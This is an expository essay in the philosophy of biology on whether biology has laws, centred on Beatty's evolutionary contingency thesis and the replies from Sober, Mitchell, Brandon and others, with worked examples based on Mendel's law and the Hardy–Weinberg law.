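# Whether biology has laws: evolutionary contingency, mechanistic explanation and the case of trained neural networks

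## What would count as a law of biology

Biology is full of generalizations. Warm-blooded animals tend to be larger in cold climates than their relatives in warm ones, nearly all life on Earth shares one genetic code, and a parent with two versions of a gene passes each of them on to about half of its offspring. Biologists call some of these generalizations laws, most famously Mendel's laws of inheritance, but philosophers dispute whether any of them is a law in the sense that physics has laws. In *Does Biology Have Laws?*, Robert Brandon (1997) counts this among the oldest questions in the philosophy of biology. He writes that it began as a way of asking whether evolutionary biology was a legitimate science. He takes that as settled, so the question is now what kind of science biology is. A similar question arises about artificial neural networks, which are computer systems whose internal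 connections are adjusted step by step during training.

What counts as a law of biology depends on what one requires of a law. Most of the literature starts from the logical empiricists, twentieth-century philosophers who tried to analyse science using logic and to base it on observation.

### Laws and accidental truths

In the logical empiricists' strict sense, a law of nature is a true, universal, empirical generalization that holds of necessity. "Universal" means that the statement covers every case of a kind, without exceptions. "Empirical" means that its truth depends on how the world is, not just on logic, mathematics or definitions. "All bachelors are unmarried" is universal and true, but it is not a law of nature because it is true by definition. Laws hold by natural necessity, which is weaker than the necessity of arithmetic. A world in which gases shrink when heated involves no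 contradiction, but exceptions to a law are still physically impossible. An accidental truth also has no exceptions, but it could have had some.

A generalization therefore needs more than truth to be a law. If everybody in a room is sitting down, "Everyone here is seated" is true, but nobody would call it a law. A true generalization can fail to be a law even when it doesn't mention a particular place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* shows this with a pair of statements from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. All spheres of gold are less than a mile in diameter, and so are all spheres of uranium. Neither statement mentions a place or a time, and both are presumably true. But uranium has a critical mass, the amount at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, and a lump of enriched uranium would blow apart long before it was a mile wide. Nothing similar prevents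 a gold sphere of that size; there just isn't one. John Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, makes the spheres a hundred metres wide and Brandon makes them a kilometre, but the size doesn't affect the argument.

Brandon distinguishes laws from accidental generalizations by whether they support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. The generalization about gold spheres fails this test because it would be false if someone collected enough gold to make one a kilometre wide. Carl Hempel gives another example in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). The generalization that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that the oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it. But even if all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald, it does not follow that Robert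 Crocker would be bald if he joined.

The counterfactual test depends partly on prior judgements about necessity. Beatty points out that people accept the counterfactual about uranium because they already believe that nature precludes such spheres. Accidental truths also hold under many suppositions. The encyclopedia article *Laws, Scientific* notes that all gold cubes would still have been smaller than a cubic mile if Jones had put on a different shirt today. A law has to hold under the right suppositions, and it is hard to say which those are without using the notion of a law.

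Hempel called the problem of defining lawlike statements "highly recalcitrant" and considered several proposals without finding one that satisfied him. A law need not have a minimum number of instances, because celestial mechanics implies a law about double stars of exactly equal mass whether or not the universe contains two such pairs. A law can also name a particular object, since Galileo's law of free fall mentions the Earth and still explains things. Philosophers have since proposed rival accounts. David Lewis held that the laws are the generalizations in whichever true system best combines simplicity with strength, and David Armstrong that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties. Van Fraassen concluded that there are no laws. Beatty grants that van Fraassen may be right about every science, but says he aims only to show that biology has no laws in any case. Without an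 agreed definition, philosophers have relied on the sphere examples, asking whether a given biological generalization is more like the statement about uranium or the one about gold.

### Explaining by covering laws

The question mattered because philosophers believed that explaining an event required laws. Hempel and Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), made it a chief aim of science to answer "why?" as well as "what?". On their account, to explain an event is to derive a statement describing it, E, from laws L₁, …, Lᵣ and statements of the initial conditions C₁, …, Cₖ, which are the particular facts of the case. The philosopher of history William Dray called such laws "covering laws".

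One of Hempel's examples is a piece of ice floating in a beaker of water. The water level stays the same as the ice melts, even though part of the ice was above the surface. By Archimedes' principle, a floating body displaces its own weight of liquid. Melting does not change the weight of the ice, so the meltwater weighs as much as the water the ice had displaced and takes up the same volume. For Hempel, understanding this result means seeing that it was to be expected, given the laws and the facts about the beaker.

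The derivation must depend on the laws. We can derive that soap bubbles first expanded from the statement that they "first expanded and then receded", but this doesn't explain why they expanded. Accidental generalizations don't explain their instances either. Harry Smith's baldness follows from the facts that every member of the school board is bald and that he is a member, but those facts don't explain why he is bald. Hempel also allowed explanations that use statistical laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he held that a patient's recovery from a streptococcus infection is explained if the patient took penicillin and a law gives patients who take it a high probability of recovering.

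Hempel's approach dominated the philosophy of science during his two decades at Princeton, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*. It required explanations to cite laws, so for anyone who accepted it, the lack of laws was a serious problem for biology. Brandon points out that if explanations need laws and evolutionary biology finds none, then evolutionary theory explains nothing. He regards that conclusion as absurd, because he thinks evolutionary theory has perhaps the greatest explanatory power of any theory in the history of science. A philosopher can avoid the conclusion by insisting that biology has laws, loosening the standard for being a law, or denying that every explanation needs one. Brandon keeps the strict standard and denies that only laws explain.

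### One piece of copper and many crows

Some empiricists also required that a few positive instances be enough to support a law, a requirement Brandon thinks later discussions have neglected. In 1843 John Stuart Mill noted that when a competent chemist reports the properties of a new substance, everyone trusts the result to hold for all samples, even if the chemist examined only one. But people would believe a reliable witness who reported catching a grey crow in some unexplored region, despite all the black crows ever seen. About a century later Nelson Goodman made the same point by noting that finding one piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that other pieces do, while finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men are. Goodman called a generalization "projectible" if one may extend it in this way from examined to unexamined cases.

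We cannot tell from the grammar of the two statements which is projectible. Mill and Goodman both held that people learn this from experience, and Brandon notes that in both pairs of examples the projectible generalization comes from physics or chemistry while the other concerns living things. He thinks biologists' practice supports this contrast. Physicists who have measured Planck's constant accurately need not measure it again elsewhere. But biologists have to keep measuring the quantities that matter most in evolution, such as the strength of selection or the rates of mutation and migration, because they differ between populations and environments. Likewise, a field experiment on one plant population gives little reason to expect the same result in another, and biologists can learn how far the result extends only by doing more field experiments.

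This is good evidence that the living world is less uniform than copper, but weaker evidence that biology has no laws. Astronomers also have to measure each planet's mass separately, and this does not undermine Newton's law of gravitation, because the law relates the masses to one another without fixing their values. A biological law could in principle relate varying quantities in the same way.

### Genes, selection and Mendel's law

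Mendel's law of segregation, the generalization that comes up most often in the dispute, concerns how organisms pass on their genes, which are inherited stretches of DNA that influence one or more traits. Alleles are alternative forms of a gene, such as those that lead to different flower colours in peas. A gamete, which is an egg or sperm cell, carries one copy of each gene, whereas the other cells of a typical sexual organism carry two. Mendel's law is that, for each gene, half of an organism's gametes carry one of the two copies and half carry the other. Exceptions include meiotic drive, in which one allele of an organism with two different alleles gets into more than half of its gametes.

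A mutation is a change in DNA. When biologists call mutations random, Beatty explains, they mean that the probability of a mutation is in no way proportional to the advantage it brings. Natural selection occurs when some heritable traits cause the organisms that have them to leave more offspring than others, so that those traits become more common in the population. Genetic drift is a change by chance in how common an allele is in a population, as when a storm happens to spare more carriers of one allele than of another. Drift has the greatest effect in small populations.

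### Smart, Ruse and Hull

J. J. C. Smart made the classic case against laws of biology in *Can Biology Be an Exact Science?* (1959) and returned to it in his book *Philosophy and Scientific Realism* (1963). For Smart, a law in the strict sense applies everywhere in space and time and contains no proper names, explicit or implicit. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books contrasts some materialists, who had believed that living things obey laws of their own that do not reduce to physics, with Smart, who denied that such laws exist.

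Smart's test case is the statement that albino mice always breed true, meaning that their offspring are also albino. If being a mouse means occupying a certain place on the evolutionary tree, the word "mouse" implicitly refers to the Earth, so the statement is not a strict law. A mouse-like creature in the Andromeda nebula would not count as a mouse. If one instead defines mice by a list of properties that all and only mice on Earth have, the statement no longer refers to the Earth, but there is no longer any reason to believe it. The universe is so big that some remote planet may well have albino animals with every property on the list that do not breed true.

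Smart attributed the difference between biology and physics to complexity. Physicists deal with simple or homogeneous things, such as electrons or a volume of gas, while even a single cell is an intricate and idiosyncratic structure. He compared biological generalizations to those about a make of radio set, which nobody expects to hold without exception because a connection may have come loose or the factory may have swapped two wires. He concluded that biology is physics and chemistry plus natural history, just as radio engineering is physics plus wiring diagrams. He knew that the laws of physics have exceptions too, such as the failure of Boyle's law at high pressure. But physicists can specify where Boyle's law fails and trust it elsewhere, even in the furthest nebula, whereas any list of exceptions to Mendel's law would leave out whatever methods of reproduction exist on other planets.

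The two halves of Smart's argument about mice are not equally strong. Galileo's law also mentions the Earth, yet Hempel still considered it explanatory. Mendel's law, as biologists usually state it, applies to sexual organisms wherever they live, not to a particular branch of the evolutionary tree. To argue against such a broad generalization, Smart had to rely on what probably happens on distant planets, about which he had no evidence.

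Michael Ruse defended laws of biology in *The Philosophy of Biology* (1973), while David Hull, in a 1974 book, found the question too difficult to settle. Both objected to treating "ecological rules" as laws because these rules have too many exceptions. The best known is Bergmann's rule, that within a warm-blooded species the races in cooler climates tend to be larger. Hull thought statements about gene expression were better candidates. In his schema, any organism with a given genetic makeup that undergoes given biochemical reactions in a given range of environments will develop given traits. According to *On the Laws in Biology* (1998), Smart and his critics Ruse and Munson all assumed that any strict laws of genetics must be among Mendel's.

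The dispute continues. Jaegwon Kim (2012), in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences*, extended Smart's argument to every science other than fundamental physics, and added that a science is no worse for lacking laws. Richard Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, replied to Beatty that evolutionary theory contains statistical laws.

### Where the positions part

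Beatty bases his argument that biology has no laws on what evolution does on Earth, without appealing to other planets as Smart does. Some of his critics reply that laws underlie the changeable outcomes of evolution. Others, including Sandra Mitchell and James Woodward, abandon the sharp distinction between laws and accidents and ask how stable a generalization is and what scientists can do with it. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver move the discussion away from laws, holding that biologists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism that produces it.

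These positions differ on two questions. The first is whether mechanisms need laws. If a description of parts and their activities explains something only because the parts behave in a lawlike way, then mechanistic explanation still relies on laws, but at the level of the parts. The second is how contingent evolution is, meaning how easily it could have turned out differently. If the same starting point and the same pressures would mostly lead to the same forms of life, many biological generalizations are somewhat lawlike, as in the uranium sphere example. If not, they are closer to accidental truths, as in the gold sphere example, however few exceptions anyone has found.

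## Beatty's argument that biology has no laws

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that the laws of nature constrain evolution only loosely and leave its details open, including whether humans would ever exist. Beatty extended this idea from particular species to generalizations, including those that biologists call laws. He named the result the evolutionary contingency thesis. His argument has four premises:

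1. Every generalization about living things is either distinctively biological or just a matter of mathematics, physics or chemistry, perhaps combined with facts about initial conditions.
2. Every distinctively biological generalization describes an outcome of evolution.
3. The outcomes of evolution are contingent, meaning that nature allows them but does not necessitate them.
4. A law of nature describes something that nature necessitates.

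It follows that no distinctively biological generalization is a law.

The mathematical, physical and chemical generalizations are those that hold of living things whatever their history. Evolution will never produce an animal exempt from Newton's laws of motion. A generalization is distinctively biological if explaining why it holds requires evolution, even if it also requires chemistry. Premise 4 is the logical empiricists' requirement that laws be naturally necessary. Beatty does not claim that the generalizations of physics meet this requirement, since for all he knows they are contingent on the history of the universe. He mostly defends premises 2 and 3, by describing how evolution makes and breaks rules.

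### How evolution makes rules

A trait can become general in a group because natural selection removes the organisms that lack it. Max Delbrück, a physicist who became a biologist, compared selection to a professor's overeager assistant who throws away the data that conflict with the professor's theory. Beatty's light-hearted example is the rule that humans are relatively hairless. Biologists disagree about why. Body hair may have harboured ticks and lice that spread disease, or it may have trapped heat once people walked upright in warm climates. Darwin thought that people had preferred less hairy mates. On each account, the rule came to hold because selection eliminated the exceptions.

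A more fundamental example is the Krebs cycle, a loop of eight chemical reactions that cells use in breaking down carbohydrates for energy. Chemistry determines which products the reactions give, with which enzymes and at which temperatures, and evolution cannot change that. But aerobic organisms, which live on oxygen, get their energy through these reactions only as long as they have the genes for making the enzymes, and evolution can make genes common or rare. Hans Krebs, who worked out the cycle, spent his later years trying to explain why it is so widespread. He argued that the alternatives are less efficient. Cells could break down acetic acid, the starting material, by a simpler series of reactions, but they would get less ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of what cells do.

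### Mendel's law and the Hardy–Weinberg law

Beatty extends his argument from hair and metabolism to the principles of evolutionary theory. He argues that a central principle of the theory depends on Mendel's law of segregation, which itself describes an outcome of evolution. Some genes contribute to an even split between the two copies of a gene when an organism forms its gametes, and others contribute to a biased one, so selection can favour either. Biologists therefore ask why the even split is so common, just as they would ask about any other widespread trait.

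The principle in question is the Hardy–Weinberg law, which states that the frequency of an allele stays the same from one generation to the next if there is no selection, mutation or migration, the population is too large for drift to matter, and organisms mate at random with respect to the gene. Suppose the gene has two alleles, A and a, and 60% of the copies in the population are A. Then the proportion of offspring with two copies of A (AA) is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the proportion with one of each (Aa) is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the proportion with two copies of a (aa) is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When these offspring reproduce, all the gametes of the AA organisms carry A and, by Mendel's law, so do half the gametes of the Aa organisms. The frequency of A in the next generation is therefore 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before.

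Now suppose that meiotic drive puts A into 90% of the gametes of Aa organisms. The frequency of A in the next generation is then 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.792. It rises to about 0.92 one generation later and about 0.98 the generation after that. A has almost replaced the other allele, although it gives no benefit to the organisms that carry it.

More generally, let p be the frequency of A and let k be the fraction of heterozygotes' gametes that carry A (heterozygotes are organisms with two different alleles). The frequency in the next generation is p² + 2p(1 − p)k. This equals p for every p if k is one half, but otherwise the frequency changes until one allele has taken over. The formula is true whatever k is, so in Beatty's scheme it belongs to mathematics, but the value of k depends on evolution. Brandon can therefore call the Hardy–Weinberg law a piece of fairly simple mathematics, which is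 right about its derivation, while Beatty calls it an evolutionary outcome, which is right about the claim that actual sexual populations fit it.

### Weak contingency

Beatty argues that the outcomes of evolution are contingent in two senses. In the weak sense, a regularity that evolution produced can disappear when conditions change. If selection favoured hairlessness in particular circumstances, nothing in nature guarantees that those circumstances will last. Mutation and drift can also undermine a regularity that depends on genes.

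The Krebs cycle and Mendel's law already have exceptions. Some organisms use the glyoxylate shunt, which bypasses the part of the cycle between isocitrate and succinate. The biochemist P. D. J. Weitzman thought that biologists should expect such variation, because organisms with different ways of life make different demands on the cycle. Many pairs of genes, in many species, segregate unevenly, contrary to Mendel's law. According to the biologist Graham Bell, many of his colleagues found it easier to imagine circumstances that would favour uneven segregation than ones that would favour Mendel's ratio.

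The philosophers Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that Beatty had mistaken cases where a law doesn't apply for cases where it is false. One can state any law in the form "if A, then B", and an organism that segregates its genes unevenly is a counterexample only if it satisfies A. Beatty agrees, but replies that in the usual version of Mendel's law, A is the condition that the organism is sexual, and organisms with meiotic drive meet that condition. Anyone who wants to save the law has to find a better A. B can't follow from that A by logic or mathematics alone, because the law would then no longer be empirical.

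### Strong contingency

In the strong sense of contingency, the same starting point under the same selection pressures can lead to different outcomes. Beatty stresses two sources of this. One is random mutation, since two similar populations may get different useful mutations, or the same ones in a different order. The other is functional equivalence, meaning that different structures can do the same job equally well. The two reinforce each other, because when a problem has several good solutions, the order in which mutations happen to arise can determine which one a population ends up with. If there were only one good solution, chance mutations might affect little more than how long the population took to reach it.

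Darwin relied on both in his 1862 book on how insects fertilize orchids. He believed that the various orchid species descended from a single original species, that they all needed insects to carry pollen from one plant to another, and that at first they had much the same insects available. But they evolved very different devices for attracting or trapping insects. Different parts of the flower do this in different species, and even where the same part has changed, it can work in different ways, so the only general outcome was cross-fertilization.

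This is suggestive, but because Darwin was reconstructing the past, he could not check that the early orchids faced the same selection pressures. If different groups lived among slightly different insects, differences in selection might explain the variety of flowers. Biologists can test strong contingency more directly by letting identical populations evolve separately under the same conditions.

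Genetic drift is another source of strong contingency, because chance can send two small populations in different directions even if the same mutations arise in both at the same time. Beatty mentions this only in his notes. He wants to show that evolution by natural selection can have contingent outcomes too. Biologists tend to describe mutation and drift as matters of chance and selection as deterministic, which could suggest that outcomes are contingent only to the extent that selection did not produce them.

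Wong finds no consensus among philosophers on what evolutionary contingency means. Raerinne (2015), in *Evolutionary Contingency, Stability, and Biological Laws*, distinguishes two versions of strong contingency in Beatty's argument, one about the stability of trajectories and the other about the stability of constancy. Raerinne thinks Beatty and his commentators have focused on the version about trajectories, although the version about constancy is the better argument against laws.

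### Three ways to rescue a law

One way to rescue Mendel's law is to build into it the conditions that favour even segregation. Sober had used the term "source laws" for generalizations about where selection pressures come from. The new law would be that, under certain circumstances, sexual organisms segregate their genes evenly because selection works against those that do not. One circumstance biologists have proposed is that heterozygotes often do better than organisms with two copies of the same allele, an advantage that even segregation helps to maintain. If the circumstances changed, the new law would still be true but would no longer apply.

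This deals with weak contingency, which is about changing conditions, but not with strong contingency. Beatty's example is Bergmann's rule, that races in cooler climates have larger bodies. The usual explanation is that a larger body has less surface for its volume, so it loses heat more slowly for its size. Doubling every dimension of an animal multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight. Biologists explain Allen's rule, that races in cooler climates have shorter ears, tails and bills, in the same way. Both rules state a condition that favours the trait, as a source law should, but both have many exceptions. Biologists have long explained exceptions to Bergmann's rule by pointing out that an animal can also keep warm by growing thicker fur or feathers, or by burrowing. So even if cold always favours keeping warm, it need not always produce large bodies.

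Beatty's case is weaker for his more important examples. He can point to actual alternatives for Bergmann's rule, but for Mendel's law and the Krebs cycle he mostly asks whether anyone can rule out other solutions to the same problem. The answer depends on how constrained evolution is. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that the parts of living things organize themselves in ways that greatly restrict what evolution can produce. If so, biological generalizations would be contingent but not highly contingent. Beatty admits that he cannot judge Kauffman's arguments. He also grants that some generalizations are more contingent than others, and that his formulation may be too simple to reflect this.

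Another strategy is to state the condition in terms of genes. Perhaps any organism with certain genes, in a suitable environment, segregates its genes evenly. Evolution could make those genes rare without making the generalization false. Beatty replies that the effect of a gene depends on an organism's other genes, which also evolve. Many evolutionary biologists think, for instance, that selection can make a beneficial gene more dominant, so that a single copy has more effect, by accumulating other genes that enhance it. The condition would therefore have to include every relevant gene and feature of the environment. The best way to be sure nothing is missing is to trace the chemical pathway from the DNA to the trait. But the generalization then describes a chain of chemical reactions, so we have less reason to call it biological as we become more certain that evolution could never falsify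 it.

Here Beatty was responding to a draft by C. Kenneth Waters, who later published his own account. Waters (1998), in *Causal Regularities in the Biological World of Contingent Distributions*, separates claims about how common something is among living things from claims about what it regularly does. He notes that a single sentence can contain both. For example, a textbook he discusses explains that the major arteries have a thick elastic layer that allows them to expand when blood enters. The presence of this layer in arteries is a contingent fact about how tissues are distributed. But vessels rich in elastin, the material of the layer, expand under pressure, and Waters calls this a causal regularity. He thinks Mendelian segregation is also a causal regularity, since organisms with the right internal make-up regularly segregate their genes evenly. He avoids the word "law", though he thinks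 these regularities have many of the features philosophers expect of laws.

The stretching of elastin is plausibly a matter of physics. This is harder to say about segregation, which biologists usually describe in terms of chromosomes and dividing cells, not chemical reactions. Beatty could reply that the regularity is not distinctively biological, however biologists describe it, because its truth does not depend on evolution. But that test makes premise 2 true almost by definition, and premise 1 then needs more support. Beatty would have to show that every generalization about living things whose truth does not depend on evolution is just mathematics, physics or chemistry.

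The third strategy is to add that the law holds "other things being equal". Beatty cites Nancy Cartwright, who remarked that this phrase means "other things being just right". A list of the right conditions would be extremely long and perhaps impossible to complete, because it must cover every course of evolution that could lead to an exception. If the defender leaves the conditions unstated, Mendel's law risks becoming the claim that sexual organisms segregate their genes evenly except when something makes them do otherwise. No observation could refute that claim, so it is not an empirical law. Beatty objects only to our inability to specify the conditions, not to such clauses in themselves.

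### Disputes about relative significance

Beatty also finds support for his thesis in the way biologists argue. They often agree that several theories are each correct for some cases, but disagree about how many cases each theory covers. He calls these relative significance disputes. For example, a new species can form after a barrier such as a mountain range divides a population, or without one, and biologists have argued for decades about the importance of each process. Beatty finds similar disputes about ageing, gene regulation, the evolution of sex and the structure of ecological communities.

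He contrasts this with Newton's rule to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. If evolution is as contingent as Beatty thinks, biologists should expect to need several theories for most subjects. He argues that the disputes support the thesis because a hypothesis gains support from what it successfully explains.

Martin Carrier (1995) replied in *Evolutionary change and lawlikeness* that physics has exceptions of the same kind. His example is the law of free fall, according to which a body near the Earth's surface falls with constant acceleration if no force other than gravity acts on it. Every parachutist falls differently, but this does not refute the law, because air resistance also acts on them. Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, agrees and adds the example of a bowling ball and a feather. Physicists have to consider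 both gravity and air resistance to explain how the feather falls, but nobody concludes from this that physics has no laws.

Sober then examines the dispute over whether selection or drift matters more in molecular evolution. According to Motoo Kimura's neutral theory, an allele is effectively neutral, meaning that drift largely determines its fate, when the product Ns is much less than 1. N is the effective size of the population, roughly the number of organisms that breed, and s measures the strength of selection on the allele. An allele with an advantage of one in ten thousand has an Ns of 0.01 in a population of a hundred and an Ns of 100 in a population of a million, so it is effectively neutral only in the smaller population. Both sides accept Kimura's model as a set of if-then statements and disagree only about the values of N and s in nature. The model can be true even if those values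 are contingent.

Sober also denies that biologists have given up Newton's rule. Biologists assume that mammals inherited hair from a common ancestor, rather than that it evolved separately in every species. He thinks scientists in both physics and biology prefer a single cause until the data require several.

The comparison with parachutists is not quite right, however. In *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology*, Deaven separates disputes about how often a cause operates from disputes about how strong it is. Gravity and air resistance both act on the same parachutist, so physicists can ask which has more effect. Beatty is mostly concerned with frequency, where one theory explains some instances and another explains the rest. Actual disputes often involve both frequency and strength. In some African lakes, cichlid fish split into new species without any external barrier,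 apparently because groups adapted to different habitats and bred mostly within them. Biologists studying these fish therefore had to ask both how strong such selection was and how often it produced new species.

Carrier's reply still works if we change the example. Someone could ask in what proportion of falls on Earth air resistance makes a noticeable difference. The answer would depend on how many raindrops, feathers and bowling balls there happen to be, but this would not count against the law of free fall. Deaven likewise thinks that relative significance disputes would arise even if biology had laws. Beatty himself exempts geology and cosmology when he suggests that Newton's ideal is more common in the physical sciences. The laws of physics apply to rocks, so if geologists have similar disputes, this is probably because rocks have complicated histories and not because geology lacks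 laws to draw on. We should therefore expect relative significance disputes whether or not Beatty is right.

Biologists may also use several theories because they haven't yet found the one that covers everything. Hull made a related argument about definitions of a species. He thought scientists should push a single account as far as it will go, because they will find out if it fails, whereas people who are content with several accounts may never look for a better one. Beatty found this difficult to answer. He replied that scientific method should depend on what we learn about the world, and that biologists shouldn't insist on unified accounts unless they have reason to think the outcomes of evolution are highly constrained.

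Beatty returned to these disputes two years later in *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?* As Deaven reads him, he doubted that they are worth settling, since the proportions are accidents of history and can change as evolution continues. Kovaka and Novick add that biologists rarely settle these disputes conclusively (*Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, 2024). Deaven answers that even a temporary figure is useful, because if selection explains most traits that biologists have studied, they have some reason to expect it to explain the next one.

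### Rosenberg's argument from complexity

In *Instrumental Biology or the Disunity of Science* (1994), Alexander Rosenberg reached nearly the same conclusion as Beatty by a different route. He allowed biology one law, the theory of natural selection. As Sober explains, Rosenberg starts from the idea that physical facts determine biological ones, which philosophers call supervenience. Many different physical arrangements can also produce the same biological property. For example, prey animals may escape predators by running, flying or blending into the background, using very different physical structures. Selection greatly increases this variety because it favours traits for what they do, whatever structures are involved. Rosenberg concludes that the living world is too complicated for us to discover laws in it. He regards biology as an instrumental discipline, which serves practical goals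 and suits our limited minds.

Beatty and Rosenberg both appeal to functional equivalence. Beatty uses it to argue that evolution could have gone differently, while Rosenberg uses it to argue that what evolution actually produced is too varied for us to capture in laws. Rosenberg's argument could therefore succeed even if evolution always had the same outcome, as long as that outcome was complicated enough.

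Sober objects that Rosenberg does not say how complicated the world must be to put laws beyond our reach. Rosenberg accepts that chemists have discovered laws, even though he thinks physical facts determine chemical facts as well as biological ones. Sober's main counterexample is fitness, which is roughly an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce. A fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium presumably have almost nothing physical in common, but biologists still have general results about fitness. According to R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, for example, the rate at which fitness increases in a population equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation that comes from the separate effects of individual alleles. Biologists can know this without knowing what makes the members of any particular species fit. Sober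 suspects that Rosenberg assumes we must know all the underlying physical laws before we can know a biological one.

This reply only partly succeeds. Sober believes that Fisher's theorem, properly stated, is a mathematical truth about populations of a certain sort, and physical variety doesn't prevent anyone from proving a theorem. Rosenberg could accept the example and still deny that biologists can discover empirical laws that hold across such variety. Sober offers no example of such a law, and he agrees that there are no empirical laws of evolution. He would rather drop the requirement that laws be empirical, and he argues that some noncontingent conditional law lies behind each contingent regularity. But his example does show that we can have general knowledge about a property even if it has countless physical bases.

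### Brandon's weaker thesis

Brandon agrees with Beatty that evolution produces contingent regularities, but he concludes only that finding fundamental laws is not biology's main aim. He allows that biology may have some laws. He supports his view by comparing experiments in physics and evolutionary biology. Physicists wanted to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, to create phenomena that might occur almost nowhere else in the universe, because even a highly artificial phenomenon can test a fundamental law. Evolutionary biologists are more wary of artificial conditions. Observing selection between groups under ideal laboratory conditions will not convince a sceptic who doubts that such conditions occur in nature.

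Brandon then argues that a contingent regularity can explain things. Suppose that biologists study one plant population for three years and find that conditions vary over space and time in a way that favours sexual over asexual reproduction. Suppose they also have good evidence that these conditions have lasted for a hundred generations, and that the plants can make both kinds of seed but make mostly sexual ones. The regularity then explains why sexual reproduction is so common in this population. It also supports the counterfactual that selection would have worked against a particular plant if it had made all its seeds asexually. It does not support similar claims about very different organisms in other environments.

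Brandon says the same about generalizations with a much wider range, such as the near-universality of the genetic code. Contingent regularities have natural necessity and explanatory power, but only within a limited range of populations and periods. They can also be projectible within that range, but they lack the unlimited projectibility of a law. He thinks philosophers have conflated these features by comparing them over different ranges.

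Brandon admits that scientists and philosophers could call such regularities laws. He advises against it because it would hide the difference he sees between physics and evolutionary biology, and the difference between mathematical truths and generalizations that depend on the history of life. He doesn't think explanations require laws, so he can accept Beatty's conclusion without giving up evolutionary explanations. But this leaves open how far any particular regularity extends.

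## Arguments that biology has laws after all

Sober's main reply to Beatty starts from the premise that something must have caused Mendel's law to hold, even if evolution made the law true and might one day make it false.

### The conditions behind a contingent rule

In Sober's general account of how a contingent rule arises, certain conditions, I, obtained at one time and caused the generalization "if P, then Q" to hold during a later period. In Mendel's case, P is that an organism is sexual, and Q is the even split between the two copies of each gene. The rule is contingent because it would not have held without I. But the same history suggests a longer generalization, which Sober labels L: if I obtains, then the rule "if P, then Q" will hold from then on. L can be true even if I never obtains, just as it can be true that a glass would break if dropped, even if no one ever drops it. So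 the rule's dependence on I does not show that L depends on anything.

Sober then argues that L is probably not contingent. Beatty holds that evolution caused organisms to segregate their genes as they do, and if causes require laws, there must be laws underlying this process. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had argued that one event can cause another without any general law connecting them. Sober grants that she may be right about what "cause" means, but he thinks scientists still expect to find a noncontingent generalization wherever one event causes another, and that her argument does not discredit this expectation.

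Beatty can answer that the argument depends on what I includes. If I covers only the starting point and the selection pressures, strong contingency is a problem for L, because the same conditions could have led to something other than Mendel's ratio. Sober allows L to be probabilistic, so that I gives the rule only a certain chance of evolving. If I also covers every mutation and every accident of survival, L may have no exceptions. But then the laws that guarantee it could be those of physics and chemistry, and Beatty's thesis already exempts whatever follows from those laws and initial conditions. The argument from causation therefore shows at most that laws govern evolution, not that any of them are biological.

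Sober responds that "distinctively biological" has two meanings. L is biological in its vocabulary, because a full statement of it would mention the variation in ancestral populations and the fitness of each variant. But on a second reading, no mathematical truth can be distinctively biological, so if L is a mathematical truth, it does not count against Beatty's claim. Sober finds it curious that, on this reading, biologists who build mathematical models of evolution would not be doing biology. He sees little point in arguing over the phrase.

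A more serious worry is that, by the same reasoning, there would be a law behind almost anything. If every member of the Greenbury school board was bald because the voters distrusted men with hair, we could write down a conditional with that prejudice and all the other relevant circumstances in place of I. We would have as much reason to call this conditional noncontingent as we have for L. Sober can accept this, since he expects laws behind causes in general. But the question was whether Mendel's law is more like the statement about uranium spheres or the one about gold spheres, and L does not help to answer it if accidental generalizations also have such conditionals behind them.

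### Mitchell's objection

Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, finds no logical error in Sober's argument but thinks his notation hides what is special about biology. The letter I stands for a complex set of conditions. The environment had to make genes for even segregation fitter than the alternatives, without other selection pressures, chance, mutation or migration overriding that advantage. These conditions are also unstable. The arrow between I and the rule stands for a complicated causal process in which very small differences in I could lead to very different outcomes.

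She contrasts this with Fourier's law of heat conduction, an example she borrows from Carrier. Under this law, heat flows from hotter to colder regions at a rate proportional to how steeply the temperature changes. She notes that it also has a background condition, that the universe is not at the same temperature throughout. But that condition was arguably fixed in the first three minutes after the universe began and will last unless the universe runs down completely, so writing it into the law would be a formality. Both laws fit the pattern "if I, then if P, then Q", so the pattern cannot show how they differ.

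The example is not ideal, because Fourier's law would still be true in a universe with a uniform temperature, where it would correctly imply that no heat flows. Uneven temperature is necessary only for the law to have interesting applications. But Mitchell's contrast doesn't depend on this detail. An engineer can use Fourier's law without checking the state of the universe, whereas a biologist who wanted to use L would have to check a long list of conditions that nobody has written down and that may not hold in the next population.

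Whether this counts against L depends on what laws are. Sober thinks a process can be lawful even if nobody can know its laws. Mitchell is interested in what scientists can do with a generalization, and a conditional that nobody can state is useless for prediction. Beatty is closer to Mitchell here, because his complaint about "other things being equal" was that we cannot list the other things.

Mitchell's argument also counts against Beatty's. Every generalization that is not a truth of logic, including the laws of physics, is contingent on something. She concludes that contingency alone cannot separate laws from accidents, and that philosophers have to ask how a generalization is contingent. Carrier had defended biological laws by pointing out that physics also has laws with restricted domains, such as those of superconductivity. Mitchell replies that he sometimes conflates two kinds of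 dependence. Under Newton's first law, a body keeps its velocity if no force acts on it, so what the body does depends on the condition in the law. In Mendel's case, the connection between condition and result itself depends on earlier history.

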